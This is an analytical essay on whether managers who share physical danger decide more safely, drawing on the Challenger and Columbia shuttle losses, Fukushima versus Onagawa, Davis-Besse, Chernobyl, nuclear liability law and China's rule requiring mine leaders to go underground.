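Managers' estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle were a thousand times lower than engineers'. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 would mean launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and that great care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried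 no people, and that the probability of success for a crewed craft was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

According to Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, risk assessors at NASA produced such numbers by first choosing a word and then translating it into a number. "Frequent" became 1 in 100 and "remote" became 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 100,000 figure was therefore based on an opinion that disaster was remote, not on a count of failures.

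Engineers disagreed with each other about the risk, as well as with managers. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman found that the manufacturer's engineers estimated a risk of 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall 1 in 300, and an independent engineer 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. The most optimistic engineers worked for the company that sold the engines, as one would expect if gain affects belief, although they may also have known the engines better.

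Columbia's last flight was the shuttle program's 113th mission and the second to end in disaster. If the risk of disaster had been 1 in 100 on each mission, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 31%, compared with less than one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep paying, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they were out of touch with their own engineers. For a manager who values their life at $10 million, flying carries an expected loss of $100 at the managers' figure and $100,000 at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. Joining the crew would therefore have given a manager a strong new incentive for caution only if they privately accepted the engineers' figure.

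### The Rogers Commission and Diane Vaughan

The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers (the Rogers Commission) explained the accident mainly as a failure of communication. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After one ring failed on a flight in 1985, NASA placed a formal restriction on later launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew it existed. The commission criticized Marshall's managers for tending to deal with serious problems internally instead of reporting them. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

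The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. She described a process she called "normalization of deviance", in which people in an organization see something that breaks their original standards, find a reason to accept it, and then treat it as normal the next time. O-rings were not meant to erode at all, but shuttles kept returning safely with eroded rings, and each safe return became a reason to approve the next flight.

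The testimony gives her a good deal of support. Boisjoly said that his main chart for the teleconference also gave the reasons Thiokol had kept flying, so the engineers too had come to accept some erosion. Feynman described the same habit among officials, who noted that a ring had eroded through only a third of the depth that would make it fail and called this a safety factor of three. He compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack.

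The two accounts suggest different remedies. If senior officials lacked information, reporting problems to them would help. But if people throughout the organization had stopped seeing erosion as a warning, a report would help only if it reached someone who still saw erosion that way.

Allinson attacks Vaughan's book for treating a series of choices as an inevitable mistake. Vaughan writes that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system", which Allinson finds hard to reconcile with calling the Challenger disaster routine. He notes that NASA chose Thiokol's booster design although it ranked last of four on engineering grounds, and that the agency flew the crew without an escape system. He also rejects the defense that middle managers broke no reporting rule, because "urgent conditions cry out for rules to be violated". Above all, he objects that Vaughan does not discuss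 the failure to tell the crew about the risk. They "died not as the heroes and heroines" of official speeches, he writes, but as unknowing victims.

Some of Allinson's criticism misses Vaughan's point. He is mostly asking who was to blame, while she was asking how people came to think the launch was acceptable, and a sincere belief can be culpable too. His criticism is stronger on the teleconference. Hardy testified that it was much like many earlier discussions about readiness to fly, which supports Vaughan. But Boisjoly and Lund both said that the usual burden of proof was reversed, and if they were right, the decision was not routine.

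A third account puts part of the responsibility on the engineers. Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued that one graph of O-ring damage against temperature for all earlier flights would have prevented the launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had tried to get the temperatures for all those flights but did not have them, and that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and measures the wrong kind of damage. Boisjoly, a co-author of the reply, was defending his own conduct, but if the engineers lacked the data, they could not have drawn the graph that night.

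### Astronauts in management

The commission noted that NASA was putting fewer astronauts into management than it had in the 1960s and 1970s. It wrote that astronauts brought "flight experience and a keen appreciation of operations and flight safety" to these jobs. This is an argument about knowledge rather than personal risk, because an astronaut who moves to a desk job is no longer in danger unless they expect to fly again.

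NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, published in 1987, lists ten current or former astronauts in important management posts. Richard Truly ran space flight for the whole agency. Robert Crippen had final authority over whether to launch and chaired the team that managed each mission. Bryan O'Connor chaired a new flight safety panel. NASA encouraged astronauts to rotate through management and then return to flying, which would give some managers a personal stake in later flights.

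The crew also gained a voice in the flight readiness review. The commander or a representative would attend, and the head of flight crew operations would certify that the crew had no unresolved issues with the mission or the hardware. But NASA held this review two weeks before launch, and Thiokol's engineers had objected the night before Challenger's launch. The head of flight crew operations also sat on the team that met the day before launch and could have spoken for the crew then, but this would have helped only if somebody had told the team about the dispute.

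The Los Angeles Times article *Astronauts Tell of Mounting Bureaucracy* reported that six current and former astronauts endorsed the commission's reforms before a House committee in 1986. They complained that their views on safety passed through too many layers before reaching top management, but warned against making astronauts the final judges of safety.

### Columbia

Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, breaking through its heat-resistant front edge. NASA (2013) gives the foam's size as roughly 21 to 27 inches by 12 to 18 inches, and its speed relative to the shuttle as more than 400 miles per hour. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot air came through the hole and melted the wing's structure from inside. All seven people on board died.

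NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted eroded O-rings. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. Yet foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable images of the tank, and staff came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another shuttle. Specialists recommended classifying the incident as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead ordered a study, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight.

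They were also short of time because NASA's leaders wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004. By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team for Columbia, had been at the meetings that cleared the shuttle to keep flying. During Columbia's flight she reread the reasoning for that decision and wrote to her superior that it "was lousy then and still is". The board concluded that her questions about the foam mostly concerned whether it would delay the next mission.

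Engineers noticed the strike on film on the second day of the flight. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so they asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have taken. That afternoon, before any analysis had started, shuttle managers indicated that they saw no safety issue. The engineers were already more concerned than the managers, and once again neither group was in danger.

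The engineers assessing Columbia were less certain than Thiokol's had been. They estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although its makers had tested it only on debris of up to 3 cubic inches and this piece of foam was about 1,200. The model predicted that the foam would go all the way through the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater usually overestimated damage. They still wanted to know exactly where the foam had hit, since some parts of the shuttle were much more vulnerable than others.

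Engineers and managers made three requests for pictures, but NASA obtained none. According to CBS News, the agency withdrew one request, and an official turned down a separate offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. Ham said that when she asked who wanted the pictures, nobody came forward. According to transcripts described by Spaceflight Now, the mission management team did not discuss the requests at its meetings. Ham had told the team on January 21 that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

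The crew heard about the foam strike a week after launch. Flight director Steve Stich emailed the commander and the pilot that it was "not even worth mentioning" and that there was "absolutely no concern" about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger*. Spaceflight Now's *Foam strike email to shuttle commander released* (2003) reports that the email was meant to keep reporters from surprising the astronauts with a question, and that NASA had not yet finished its analysis when Stich sent it.

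The crew would have had good reason to want an inspection if they had understood the danger. They could not see the damaged part of the wing from inside the shuttle, so one of them would have had to go on a spacewalk to look at it. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, e-mailed a manager on January 19 to ask whether anyone had requested an inspection by the crew, but received no answer.

Having former astronauts in senior posts did not change the outcome. Bryan O'Connor, who had chaired the safety panel in 1987, was by then head of safety at NASA headquarters. He heard during the first week of the flight that people wanted pictures, but no request followed. William Readdy, another former astronaut, held Truly's old post as head of space flight. Three days before the shuttle was due to land, he agreed to accept pictures only if taking them did not interfere with other work, and none arrived.

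O'Connor and Readdy had both flown on the shuttle and knew what a crew risked. But they were not on this flight, and the program's managers had already judged the foam harmless. Their case suggests that having once been in danger is a weak safeguard when the people in charge believe there is no danger now. It does not show that former astronauts make no difference as managers, because a launch that one of them quietly postponed would not have led to an inquiry.

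## Accident inquiries: nuclear plant staff and utility executives

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Almost three years earlier, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, had calculated that a wave of about that height was possible and had told an executive. In the Challenger case, by contrast, senior NASA officials said they had never heard about the objections to the launch.

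### From the control room to the board

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the fuel can melt and release radioactive material if nothing cools it. Shift operators in the control room and workers who go out to open valves or repair pumps are among the first people in danger. The plant manager normally works on the same site. Head-office engineers, executives and directors may be far away. TEPCO's were in Tokyo, more than 200 kilometers from Fukushima Daiichi. Nearby residents may be exposed to radiation or have to leave their homes, but they have no part in running the plant.

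Operators have no control over budgets, but they can stop the reactor. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses operators individually. An industry standard that the NRC has endorsed gives them the authority and the responsibility to shut a reactor down if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. They do not have to ask the plant manager or head office first, though managers decide when to restart. In an emergency, a licensed senior operator can also approve an action that breaks the plant's license conditions if protecting the public requires it.

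This authority works best against dangers that appear on the instruments. An operator who sees the cooling system lose pressure can act within seconds, but no gauge shows that a plant is too close to sea level. Only people who control large budgets can fix that, and they also have other responsibilities. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) calls safe operation the owner's overriding responsibility, but also lists supplying power reliably and protecting the company's investment.

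In Japan the government promoted nuclear power and left private companies to run it. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) cites an earlier inquiry's finding that this arrangement let utilities excuse themselves by saying they had met the government's standards.

### The 15.7-meter estimate

The site of Fukushima Daiichi was originally a bluff 35 meters high. TEPCO cut 25 meters off it before building, to save money and make equipment easier to move, according to *Why You Haven’t Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station* (Ryu and Meshkati, 2014). This left reactors 1 to 4 about 10 meters above the sea. The original design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 meters, the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960.

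According to the Science Council of Japan's *我が国の原子力発電所の津波対策* (2019), a report on tsunami defenses at Japanese nuclear plants, TEPCO raised that figure to 5.7 meters in 2002, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and lifted some of its seawater pumps. That same year, the government's earthquake research body warned that an earthquake like the one that caused a huge tsunami farther north in 1896 could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none was on record. The society's method came with maps of known earthquake sources, which showed none in that stretch.

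Nobody seriously disputed the damage a large tsunami would do. In 2006 TEPCO told the regulator that water one meter above the ground at reactor 5 would knock out the electricity supply. A legal text released by the Japanese science ministry (MEXT, 2026) includes a warning that the motors of the emergency seawater pumps stood exactly at the predicted water level and would fail about a minute after water reached them. In 2007 a government safety agency studied 16 past incidents at nuclear plants and found only one that mattered much for safety, a 1999 flood at the Le Blayais plant in France. For reactors of the types at Fukushima Daiichi, the agency put the chance that a similar flood would damage the core at between 0.15% and 3.5%, and it recommended watertight doors. The Science Council concluded that the industry had focused on debating whether such a tsunami could happen and had spent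 too little time on how to survive one.

In early 2008 TEPCO's engineers asked an outside expert about the government's warning. The expert said that nobody could rule out a great earthquake off Fukushima and that TEPCO should allow for one. The engineers took a model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it south and calculated the height of the wave. It would have reached 9.3 meters near reactor 2, 10.2 meters near reactor 5 and 15.7 meters at the southern edge of the site, and the water around the reactor 4 building would have been 2.6 meters deep.

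They presented this in June to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. A breakwater would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. On July 31, Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study which earthquake model was right, and not to start on defenses in the meantime. One of the engineers, Makoto Takao, later testified that the decision was so unexpected that the strength went out of him. Another TEPCO engineer, quoted in *Nuclear industry ignored threat of tsunami on eve of 3/11*, said colleagues had already begun to discuss countermeasures. "I feel so bad about it," the engineer said.

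TEPCO's chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, heard a weaker version of the estimate in February 2009, at a meeting where a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 meters was possible. The regulator did not receive the 15.7-meter figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. AP (2012) obtained a briefing paper from that day in which TEPCO promised a fuller assessment in seven months.

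TEPCO argued that the calculation was only a trial. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". The company later argued in court that even experts disagreed about how to estimate the size of the earthquake, according to McCurry's *Fukushima power plant operator 'knew of need to protect against tsunami'*. It could also point to two prefectures' forecasts from 2007, which both put the wave at Fukushima Daiichi at about 5 meters.

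The uncertainty was real, but it did not by itself justify waiting. A ¥50 billion wall that would have prevented a ¥13 trillion accident was worth building if the chance of such a tsunami over the plant's remaining life was above about 0.4%. The government's assessment put the chance of a great earthquake in any one stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 2% in ten. Someone who thought the assessment had only a one-in-four chance of being right should still have built the wall.

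That assumes the wall would have worked. In a 2022 case about the government's liability, Japan's Supreme Court reasoned that a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake and flooded the site from the east as well as the south. Watertight doors would have been cheaper and would have helped whichever direction the water came from.

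Another operator did act on an uncertain forecast. In 2007 Ibaraki prefecture published a tsunami estimate higher than the one in use at the Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima. According to the Science Council, the plant's owner recalculated and raised the walls around its seawater pumps to 7 meters. The 2011 tsunami reached at most 6.2 meters there, above the pumps but below the walls.

Lawyers for the victims see a financial motive in TEPCO's delay. Kaido (2019), in *真実を隠すことはできない！*, calls the request for further study a way of buying time, and argues that senior executives had earlier approved a plan to build defenses based on the government's warning. A TEPCO manager told prosecutors that the company feared having to shut down the reactors while it built the defenses, when an earthquake had already closed its largest plant and pushed the company into a loss. The judges at the executives'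 criminal trial doubted his account. If he was right, what the executives stood to lose from a shutdown explains the delay better than their distance from the plant.

### Masao Yoshida in Tokyo and at the plant

Masao Yoshida was the manager who mentioned the 14-meter wave in 2009. He ran the head-office department responsible for the tsunami question and was involved when Muto put off building defenses. The government's investigation committee reported that both men thought such a tsunami would not actually come. Yoshida became site chief at Fukushima Daiichi in June 2010 and was there on March 11, 2011.

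The earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity supply, and diesel generators started automatically. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami reached a height of 14 to 15 meters at the site and flooded the generators. Over the following days, Yoshida sent staff into dark, radioactive buildings to open valves by hand. On March 12, a TEPCO executive, Ichiro Takekuro, telephoned from the prime minister's office and told Yoshida to stop pumping seawater into reactor 1. Yoshida announced over the video link to Tokyo that he was stopping, but he had quietly told his staff to keep pumping. On March 15, he sent about 650 people away and stayed with about 70.

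Yoshida is one of the few people in these inquiries who dealt with the same hazard first from a safe office and then from beside it. He accepted delay when he worked in Tokyo but refused it at the plant. The danger could explain this change, but so could his better information. In Tokyo he had been judging a computer model, whereas by March 12 he knew that the reactor was overheating and knew more about its condition than anyone in Tokyo.

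The nine months before the tsunami are a better test, because he worked next to the reactors then and knew about the estimate. The plant still had no new defenses when the wave arrived. But a site chief could not have ordered a breakwater on his own authority, and the engineers' society was still studying the question. He also doubted that such a tsunami would come, so moving to the plant gave him little new reason for caution.

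The heaviest losses fell on people with no role in the company. More than 40 hospital patients died after the authorities evacuated them, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025), and well over 100,000 residents had to leave their homes. The plant had supplied electricity to the Tokyo region, so many of these people barely benefited from it. Sato works for the electricity industry's research institute and comes from a town in the evacuated zone. In *Social Responsibilities of Engineers Engaged in Mega Technologies*, he says he still thinks Japan needs nuclear power, but admits he would not know how to answer a neighbor who told him to build the next plant near the people who use the electricity.

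### Onagawa and the story of Yanosuke Hirai

The Onagawa plant was about 60 kilometers closer to the earthquake's epicenter than Fukushima Daiichi. A tsunami about 13 meters high reached it, but all three reactors shut down safely. The main difference was that its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.8 meters above sea level.

The popular explanation credits Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president of the company. *‘Sense of duty’ prevented another Fukushima nuclear disaster*, which summarizes a Japanese newspaper profile, says he was apparently the only person on the project who wanted 14.8 meters, while colleagues thought 12 was enough. Ryu and Meshkati likewise describe him as a vice president who insisted on safety despite constant disagreement, and credit him with helping to create a safety culture that TEPCO lacked.

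This story would support the view that character matters more than incentives, but the evidence for it is thin. Sato traced it to Tatsuji Oshima, an engineer whom Hirai had trained, and added details from other people from the company. Oshima was also the source for Read (2012), an American journalist whose article spread the story in English. In Oshima's version, Hirai spoke strongly about a tsunami in 869, many people disagreed, and the company's president took Hirai's side.

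The company's own account is different. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012) reports that Tohoku Electric already favored a height of about 15 meters when it set up a committee of nine experts in 1968. The experts discussed the tsunamis of 869 and 1611 and agreed that about 15 meters was enough. The journalist Yoshiko Sakurai examined the committee's minutes for 1968 and 1969 and describes them in *Why Experts Must Be Utilized to Overcome Nuclear Power Accidents* (2012). By her account, a vice president, Norio Suzuki, put the recommendation forward and the president approved it. Neither account mentions Hirai.

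Sources also disagree about Hirai's job. Ryu and Meshkati write that he was vice president of Tohoku Electric from 1960 to 1975 and joined the committee in 1963, five years before the company says it existed. Sato writes that he worked at a research institute from 1964. If Sato is right, Hirai could advise the company but could not decide for it. He may still have persuaded people before the committee first met, which would explain why the company already favored 15 meters. The height of the site is well documented, but nobody has published comparable evidence that one man persuaded the company to choose it.

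The records do show that the company took old tsunamis seriously. Its first survey suggested a wave of only about 3 meters, and it built almost five times higher. It kept checking, and the estimate rose to 9.1 meters in 1987 and 13.6 meters in 2002. It also had some luck. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a meter (Obonai and Watanabe, 2015, *Onagawa nuclear power station which have overcome the 3.11 earthquakes*), so the plant escaped by about 80 centimeters. If it had been built at 12 meters, it would have stood under 2 meters of water. Some seawater got in anyway through an opening for a tide gauge and disabled two of reactor 2's three emergency generators.

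Tohoku Electric's headquarters were in Sendai, about 70 kilometers from the plant, so its executives were not in much more danger than TEPCO's. But they worked in a region where people had long remembered past tsunamis. Ryu and Meshkati quote a man who worked on the project asking what anyone in Tohoku could be thinking about if not tsunamis. Knowledge and belief explain the contrast between the two companies better than personal danger does. The companies also faced different costs, because TEPCO would have had to protect reactors that were already running, whereas Tohoku Electric decided how high to build its plant before construction began.

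### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to having an accident. The cooling water in its reactor contained boric acid. In 2001, inspectors at another plant found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid, or reactor head. If a tube broke off, high-pressure water would pour out. The NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect their tubes by the end of the year.

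FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the reactor running until it refueled at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised and let it run until February 16. The NRC's inspector general later found that the staff did this in large part to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy.

In March 2002, workers repairing the tubes found a hole in the head about the size of a football. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 6 inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch. The NRC later estimated that the chance of damage to the reactor core over the previous year had been about 6 in 1,000.

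A photograph taken in 2000 shows rust-colored deposits running down the head, and the crew that cleaned it that year left some of them in place. In the fall of 2001, FirstEnergy assured the NRC that earlier inspections had covered nearly all of the head, although the deposits had hidden much of it. The company's own investigation blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum the rules required.

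Prosecutors charged engineering manager David Geisen, engineer Andrew Siemaszko and contractor Rodney Cook with deceiving the NRC. Juries convicted Geisen in 2007 and Siemaszko in 2008, and acquitted Cook. Geisen and Siemaszko each received a fine and three years' probation, and Geisen also received four months of home confinement. The company admitted that its employees had misled the NRC. It paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, on top of a $5.45 million NRC fine. Prosecutors did not charge any senior executive, including the vice president who signed the first misleading letter.

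How much the convicted men knew is still uncertain. In 2009 an NRC licensing board considered the same statements and decided that the agency had not proved Geisen knew they were false. Siemaszko's supporters said that he had pressed for a proper cleaning and that the company had made him a scapegoat.

Geisen and Siemaszko worked at the plant. If the juries were right, they helped keep running a reactor that could have harmed them, and they stood to gain far less than the company did. They may have feared for their jobs, but more likely they did not think the reactor head was in danger, because nobody in the industry expected a hole of that size.

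### Chernobyl

On the night of April 26, 1986, deputy chief engineer Anatoly Dyatlov was in the control room at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, directing a test of whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen far below the level planned for the test, and operators had withdrawn most of the control rods to raise it again. Dyatlov went ahead with the test. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods' graphite tips increased the reaction at first, and the reactor exploded.

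Dyatlov received a dose of radiation that could have killed him. Two of the operators beside him died within weeks. They had about as strong a personal reason to be careful as anyone could, but they did not know that the shutdown button could make things worse. The designers had seen signs of this problem at another plant in 1983 and had not properly warned the operators. In 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had earlier mostly blamed the operators, gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

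### Who faced the courts

| People | Bodily exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three TEPCO executives, tried for negligence | None at their desks in Tokyo | Acquitted in 2019; two acquittals became final in 2025 |
| The same three and TEPCO's former president, sued by shareholders | None at their desks in Tokyo | Ordered to pay ¥13.32 trillion in 2022; reversed in 2025 |
| Davis-Besse engineering manager and engineer | Worked at the plant | Convicted of deceiving the NRC |
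| Chernobyl's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer | Worked at the plant; Dyatlov had severe radiation sickness | Sentenced to ten years each |

In these cases, the courts punished people who worked at the plants and cleared those who worked far away, but the charges also differed. The Davis-Besse engineers were tried for what they had told a regulator, which prosecutors could check by comparing letters with photographs. To convict the TEPCO executives of failing to act, prosecutors had to show that the executives should have foreseen the tsunami.

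Japanese prosecutors twice declined to charge Katsumata, Muto and Takekuro over the Fukushima disaster, but a panel of citizens forced the case to trial. According to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*, the defendants said that they knew of studies about tsunamis but did not manage daily operations and trusted those in charge of nuclear safety. Newsday reported that in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro, holding that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable. Katsumata had died the year before.

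The civil case relied on much the same evidence. Forty-eight shareholders sued on TEPCO's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.32 trillion ($97 billion), according to Fortune (2022). The judges wrote that the four "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", as translated in The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). They also thought making the buildings watertight could have prevented the accident.

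In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed this ruling. It held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025) and that the long-term forecasts were not "pressing data" that required immediate action (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

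The two courts disagreed about how reliable a warning must be before an executive has to act on it. If executives have to act only on settled science, they can reduce their legal exposure by commissioning another study, as Muto did, whatever his reasons. A duty to act on any credible warning may make them prefer not to hear about one. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for extremely unlikely but extremely damaging accidents. The size of the 2022 award hardly matters for deterrence, since four people could never have paid more than a tiny fraction of it.

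### The Price-Anderson Act

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Congress passed it because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Each plant must carry about $500 million of insurance. If claims from the public exceed that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the rest, up to about $166 million per reactor, payable over several years. The total available is roughly $16 billion. The industry does not have to pay claims above that, though Congress has promised to consider further help for victims.

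Suppose an accident caused $100 billion of harm to the public. A company that owned only the damaged reactor would pay about $166 million beyond its insurance, or less than 0.2% of the harm. A careful company with one reactor on the other side of the country would pay the same. Victims or taxpayers would bear about $84 billion. In return, victims of a serious release can claim without proving that the company was negligent.

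The owner would also lose the reactor, and that loss has no legal limit. The two-year shutdown of Davis-Besse cost FirstEnergy around $600 million, more than three times the $166 million payment, even though no radiation had escaped. Utilities therefore have a strong financial reason to prevent a meltdown, but much less reason to pay for equipment, such as filters that catch radioactive material, that would protect the neighbors after a meltdown had destroyed the reactor.

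Owners also have a reason to watch each other, because they all pay when any one of them has an accident. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect member plants.

Removing the limit would not necessarily make the owner pay. Japanese law set no limit on TEPCO's liability, but the company could not afford the cost of Fukushima. This is an example of the judgment-proof problem. The government lent TEPCO money to compensate the victims and took control of the company in 2012.

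## When decision-makers share the danger or workers can stop the job

One way to close a split between the people in danger and the people in charge is to have the decision-makers share the danger, which China tried in its coal mines in 2010. The other is to give workers the authority to stop the job, an approach that companies on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had already adopted when it exploded that same year.

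### China's mine-leader rule

Accidents in Chinese coal mines killed 2,631 people in 2009, by the official count, and the toll rose in the first half of 2010. That July, Premier Wen Jiabao ordered mine leaders to go underground with their workers. Claims Journal's *China Takes Safety Steps But Mines Still Deadly* reported that international mining experts knew of no other country that required this.

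The State Administration of Work Safety, then China's workplace safety regulator, turned the order into a detailed regulation that took effect on October 7, 2010. On every shift, a leader must go down and come up with the workers. "Leader" covers the head of the mine, the rest of its management team and the deputy chief engineers. The head must work at least five of these shifts a month. The mine must post the name of each shift's leader at the pithead, and each leader must hand over to the next one underground. Leaders must inspect the coal face, the tunneling and the ventilation, and order everyone out as soon as danger appears.

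Workers also gained some authority. If no leader goes down into the mine, they may refuse to go down, and their employer is not allowed to cut their pay or dismiss them for refusing.

The heaviest fines apply when an accident happens and no leader was underground. These fines are set according to China's four official classes of accident. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) describes the classes, which depend mainly on the number of deaths, though injuries and economic losses also count.

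| Deaths in the accident | Fine on the mine | Fine on the head of the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | 500,000 yuan | 30% of the previous year's income |
| 3 to 9 | 1 million yuan | 40% |
| 10 to 29 | 5 million yuan | 60% |
| 30 or more | 20 million yuan | 80% |

These amounts are from the regulation as amended in 2015. AFP's *China bans mine bosses from sending assistants down shafts* (2010) put the original maximum fine on a mine at 5 million yuan, about $746,000. If a leader fails to go underground and nothing goes wrong, the mine pays 150,000 yuan and its head pays 10,000.

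Under the rule, mine heads face only part of the danger that miners face. A mine that runs three shifts a day has about 90 shifts a month, and its head can meet the minimum by going underground for five of them. A miner who works 25 shifts a month is underground five times as often and earns much less.

A manager who goes underground can also check whether the fans are running instead of relying on a report. So if the rule did make mines safer, better information might be the reason.

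### Seven assistants in Guangxi

One mine found a way around the rule before it took effect. Branigan (2010) reported that a privately owned mine in the southern region of Guangxi had promoted seven workers to "assistants to managers" and planned to send them down as its leaders. A manager, Li Jian, told China Daily that the rule did not define exactly who counted as a leader. Another employee said that the "big leaders and bosses have other important things to do".

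According to SHINE's *Rule ruse*, the new assistants no longer had to dig coal and earned more than before, and a regional official in charge of mine safety took the company's side. But within days the national regulator's spokesman announced that assistants did not count as leaders and that companies could not send them in leaders' place, AFP reported.

The company said that the assistants were experienced technicians. David Creedy, a former mine consultant quoted by Claims Journal, doubted that it was wise to send down managers who were not mining engineers, because he thought they would not know how to find problems and other people would have to look after them. A good technician may well be better than the owner at inspecting a mine. But the people who set production targets would still be on the surface, and a technician whom the owner has just promoted is in a weak position to stop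 production against the owner's wishes.

Some other managers evaded the rule by formally resigning and giving their titles to miners while keeping control, according to RFA's *China Mines Skirt Safety Rule*. After a gas explosion killed 35 workers at an illegal mine in Yunnan province in November 2011, the manager on duty, who had been asleep elsewhere, smeared dust on his face and told investigators that he had escaped through a tunnel.

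RFA reviewed official media reports of dozens of mine accidents in 2012 and found only one with a manager or supervisor among the casualties. In that accident, the ground caved in on a manager and a safety inspector who were checking ventilation equipment with eight workers while the mine was not producing coal.

This suggests that many managers stayed on the surface, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Tim Wright, a specialist in China's coal industry, told RFA that the safest mines might be obeying the rule and avoiding accidents, so they would never appear in accident reports. Most shifts also have only one leader. If an accident harms 5 out of 100 people underground at random, the leader will be among them once in 20 accidents. A few dozen accidents of that size would harm only one or two leaders even if every mine complied. Large disasters are stronger evidence because they are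 more likely to harm a leader who is underground. An explosion in Sichuan province in August 2012 killed 48 miners and injured 49, and RFA found no report of a manager among them. Wright still thought that managers had ignored the rule where they could.

### Why the fall in deaths proves little

Deaths in Chinese coal mines fell faster after 2010, which is consistent with the rule having worked. They had already been falling by an average of about 13% a year between 2002, when almost 7,000 people died, and 2009. In 2011, the first full year of the rule, they fell by 19% to 1,973, and in the first eight months of 2012 they were 32% lower than a year earlier.

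But the government made many other changes at the same time. It closed small mines, which had much higher death rates, or merged them into large state-owned ones. It tied the pay and promotion of local officials to the number of deaths in their districts. From April 2012 it required mines with a lot of explosive gas to spend at least 30 yuan per ton of coal on safety. Wright told RFA that better ventilation and gas extraction accounted for major improvements.

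The official figures also leave out deaths that mines concealed. Yang and colleagues collected 180 cases of concealment that later came to light, involving 1,053 deaths. More than two-thirds happened at fully licensed mines, and local officials had helped in one case in six. In 27 of the cases, the mine reported the accident but not all of the deaths, nearly always to keep the accident in a lower severity class. After an explosion at the Babao mine in 2013, for example, the first report gave 29 deaths, one fewer than the minimum for the top class, when 36 people had died.

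The fines in the mine-leader rule rise at the same thresholds. Under the amended rule, the fine for a mine with no leader underground increases by 15 million yuan at the thirtieth death, which adds another reason to conceal a death.

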